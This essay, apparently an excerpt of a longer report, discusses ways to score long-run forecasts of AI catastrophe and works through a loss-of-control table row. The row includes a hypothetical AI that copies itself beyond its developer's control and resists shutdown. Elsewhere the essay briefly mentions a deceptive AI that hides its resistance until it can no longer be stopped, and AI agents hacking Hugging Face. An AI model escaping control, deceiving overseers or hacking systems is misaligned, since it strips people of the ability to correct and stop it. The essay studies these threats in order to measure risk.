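Forecasters have good reason to write down the size of each revision in advance. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A forecaster who waits for the news before deciding what it means may well make the same mistakes. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus invites the public to forecast the extinction question, four of the indicators, and the chance of extinction given each indicator's result. Metaculus can score the indicator forecasts at their deadlines, but not the forecasts of extinction that depend on them.

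### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. They can pay people without waiting for the outcome, so the question can be about 2100. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by researching it carefully too.

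The method's weakness is that forecasters can agree without careful research. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie winning a prize if they all forecast the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all write zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and they expect careful work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million is stable. The method therefore depends on choosing people with strong records who are known to be conscientious.

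It also gives people a reason to ignore evidence that others lack. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

In their first experiment, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. They told the first that its forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, the second that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third that its forecasts wouldn't be scored. The groups' median results were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. On this measure, reciprocal scoring was about as good as ordinary scoring, and both were better than no scoring. On a second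 measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51).

This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but only on questions that the panel could answer fairly well. Their second study is closer to the problem of AI risk. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how thirteen policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but both were far too optimistic about the number of deaths. The median of their combined forecasts was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in 2021 by late September.

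This problem is worse for AI risk, because the forecasters have mostly read the same arguments. Someone who believes the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, but expects the other team's median to be 2%, will earn most by writing 2%. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged about 15%. A compiler who uses the method should also collect private estimates that don't affect anyone's pay.

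### Coherence checks

Some estimates must be wrong because they contradict each other. As with the nested versions of the automated attack, one part of a scenario can't be less likely than the whole scenario. An event also can't be more likely to happen by 2050 than by 2100.

McCaslin and colleagues designed their survey to catch forecasts that contradict each other. Suppose someone gives extinction a 5% chance, a deceptive AI incident a 40% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if the incident happens. The probability that the incident happens and extinction follows is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, which is more than the 5% they gave for extinction overall. Respondents were told about such contradictions and asked to revise their answers.

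Analysts also often make mistakes with annual risks. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year means about a 53% chance over 75 years. An analyst who writes "1% a year" and "10% by 2100" must expect the annual risk to fall sharply, and should say why.

These checks take little work, and whoever compiles the table can run them the day it is finished. But they can only find contradictions. An analyst can pass them all whether they give every AI catastrophe a 0.001% chance or a 90% chance. When two numbers conflict, the checks also don't show which is wrong, and an analyst can remove the conflict by changing the more accurate one.

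### Testing the revisions

People may revise a long-run estimate many times before its deadline, and the pattern of revisions can reveal a fault even if nobody knows the outcome. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If someone responds correctly to evidence, the two should be equal on average, because a person who keeps changing their mind for good reasons should also be getting closer to certainty.

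They illustrate this with the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

The rule follows from a line of algebra. When an estimate changes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). Because *p* should already include any expected revision, the possible values of *q* should average to *p*, so this difference should average to zero.

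Now suppose an analyst's estimate goes from 0.10 to 0.30, back to 0.10, and up to 0.30 again. Each change is 0.20, so the movement is 3 × 0.20², or 0.12. Despite this much movement, the analyst has become less certain. Uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.21, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.12.

One such path may look bad, but it can't show a fault, because real evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. For someone who responds correctly to evidence, the chance of a rise from 10% to 30% is at most one in three, and the chance of a fall from 30% to 10% is at most seven in nine. A faultless analyst could therefore follow the whole path up to about 9% of the time. Over many independent paths, good and bad luck should cancel out, so a persistent excess of movement suggests that the analysts are overreacting. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use their main test only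 when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 25 paths like this one.

They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than uncertainty fell, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market nearly passed the test. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied it to a national survey of what Americans expected to earn and found movement more than five times the fall in uncertainty.

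The test is much less useful for very small probabilities. One superforecaster in the *Conditional Trees* study changed an estimate from 0.1% to 0.4%, which adds only 0.000009 to the total, so it would take more than 300,000 such changes to reach 3. An analyst who never revises an estimate also passes, because the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero. The test also requires the paths to be independent, which estimates about AI seldom are.

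### A loss-of-control claim as a row

The row below applies these ideas to the claim that people will lose control of AI, with disastrous results. All the probabilities are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2100, AI systems acting against the instructions of the people responsible for them cause more than a million deaths |
| Condition on policy | Until the end of 2035, neither the United States nor China requires outside approval before a developer deploys its most capable models |
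| Likelihood | 10% |
| Confidence level | Low, because there is no precedent and experts disagree widely |
| Exclusion indicator, due 31 December 2030 | AI systems keep many people from money, voting or other basics, under the thresholds of McCaslin and colleagues (for example, freezing assets that affect 1% of a country's population for over a year). Chance: 10% |
| Escape indicator, due 31 December 2035 | An AI system copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control, and the developer or a government agency reports needing more than 30 days to shut down every copy. Chance: 50% if the exclusion happened, 20% if it didn't |
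| Estimate after 2030 | 28% if the exclusion happened, 8% if it didn't |
| Estimate after 2035 | 40% if both happened, 16% if only the exclusion did, 20% if only the escape did, 5% if neither did |

The four final estimates have chances of 5%, 5%, 18% and 72%, and their weighted average is 10%, which matches the opening likelihood, as it should. A compiler who raised the estimate for "neither" from 5% to 10% would have to raise the opening likelihood to 13.6% or lower some of the other figures.

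The escape indicator is narrower than the power-seeking question McCaslin and colleagues used, which counts hacking among the behaviours that might lead a developer to disable an AI system. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so a question that any hacking could settle might already be close to a yes answer, and would no longer distinguish a safe future from a dangerous one.

If AI systems exclude many people from basic services in 2029, governments will be more likely to pass the law, and the policy condition would then void the row in the cases where the worry was justified. The compiler can also enter both indicators as separate rows without the condition, so that they count whatever governments do. To estimate the approval rule's effect, the compiler could add a row for the risk if both countries introduced the rule tomorrow with everything else unchanged, and compare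 it with the risk if they decided tomorrow not to introduce it. The 10% is unsuitable for that comparison because governments may fail to act precisely when nothing alarming has happened.

By 2036, a scorer could check the forecasts for the two indicators and whether a separate panel's estimates had moved as predicted in the row. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the indicators should reduce the uncertainty in the original 10% estimate by only about 9%.

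### Do the indicators track the final risk?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can check the link between the indicators and the catastrophe. If neither event happens and the panel lowers its estimate to 5%, the true risk could still be 0.1% or 60%. An AI system that could deceive its developers might behave well until they could no longer stop it, so even the most dangerous case could produce a decade without incidents. Developers who know the list might also fix the listed symptoms without fixing the cause. Accuracy on near-term questions may also be a poor guide to long-run risk, as it was in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

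Supporters of indicators can reply that they test people's reasons, even if they can't test the final estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is high because AI systems will soon resist being shut down loses that reason if years pass without a case. They can keep their estimate, but they have to give a new reason, and readers can see the change. Anyone who expects a deceptive AI to hide its resistance should say so beforehand. If a decade without incidents wouldn't lower their estimate, an incident can't raise it either, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to today's.

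This reply justifies adding indicators to a table, as long as readers don't treat a correct forecast of an indicator as support for the 10%. The reply is weakest for a catastrophe that would come without warning, where the compiler may have nothing better than coherence checks and reciprocal scoring. After 2030, McCaslin and colleagues hope to check whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to use its 2030 results to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risk.
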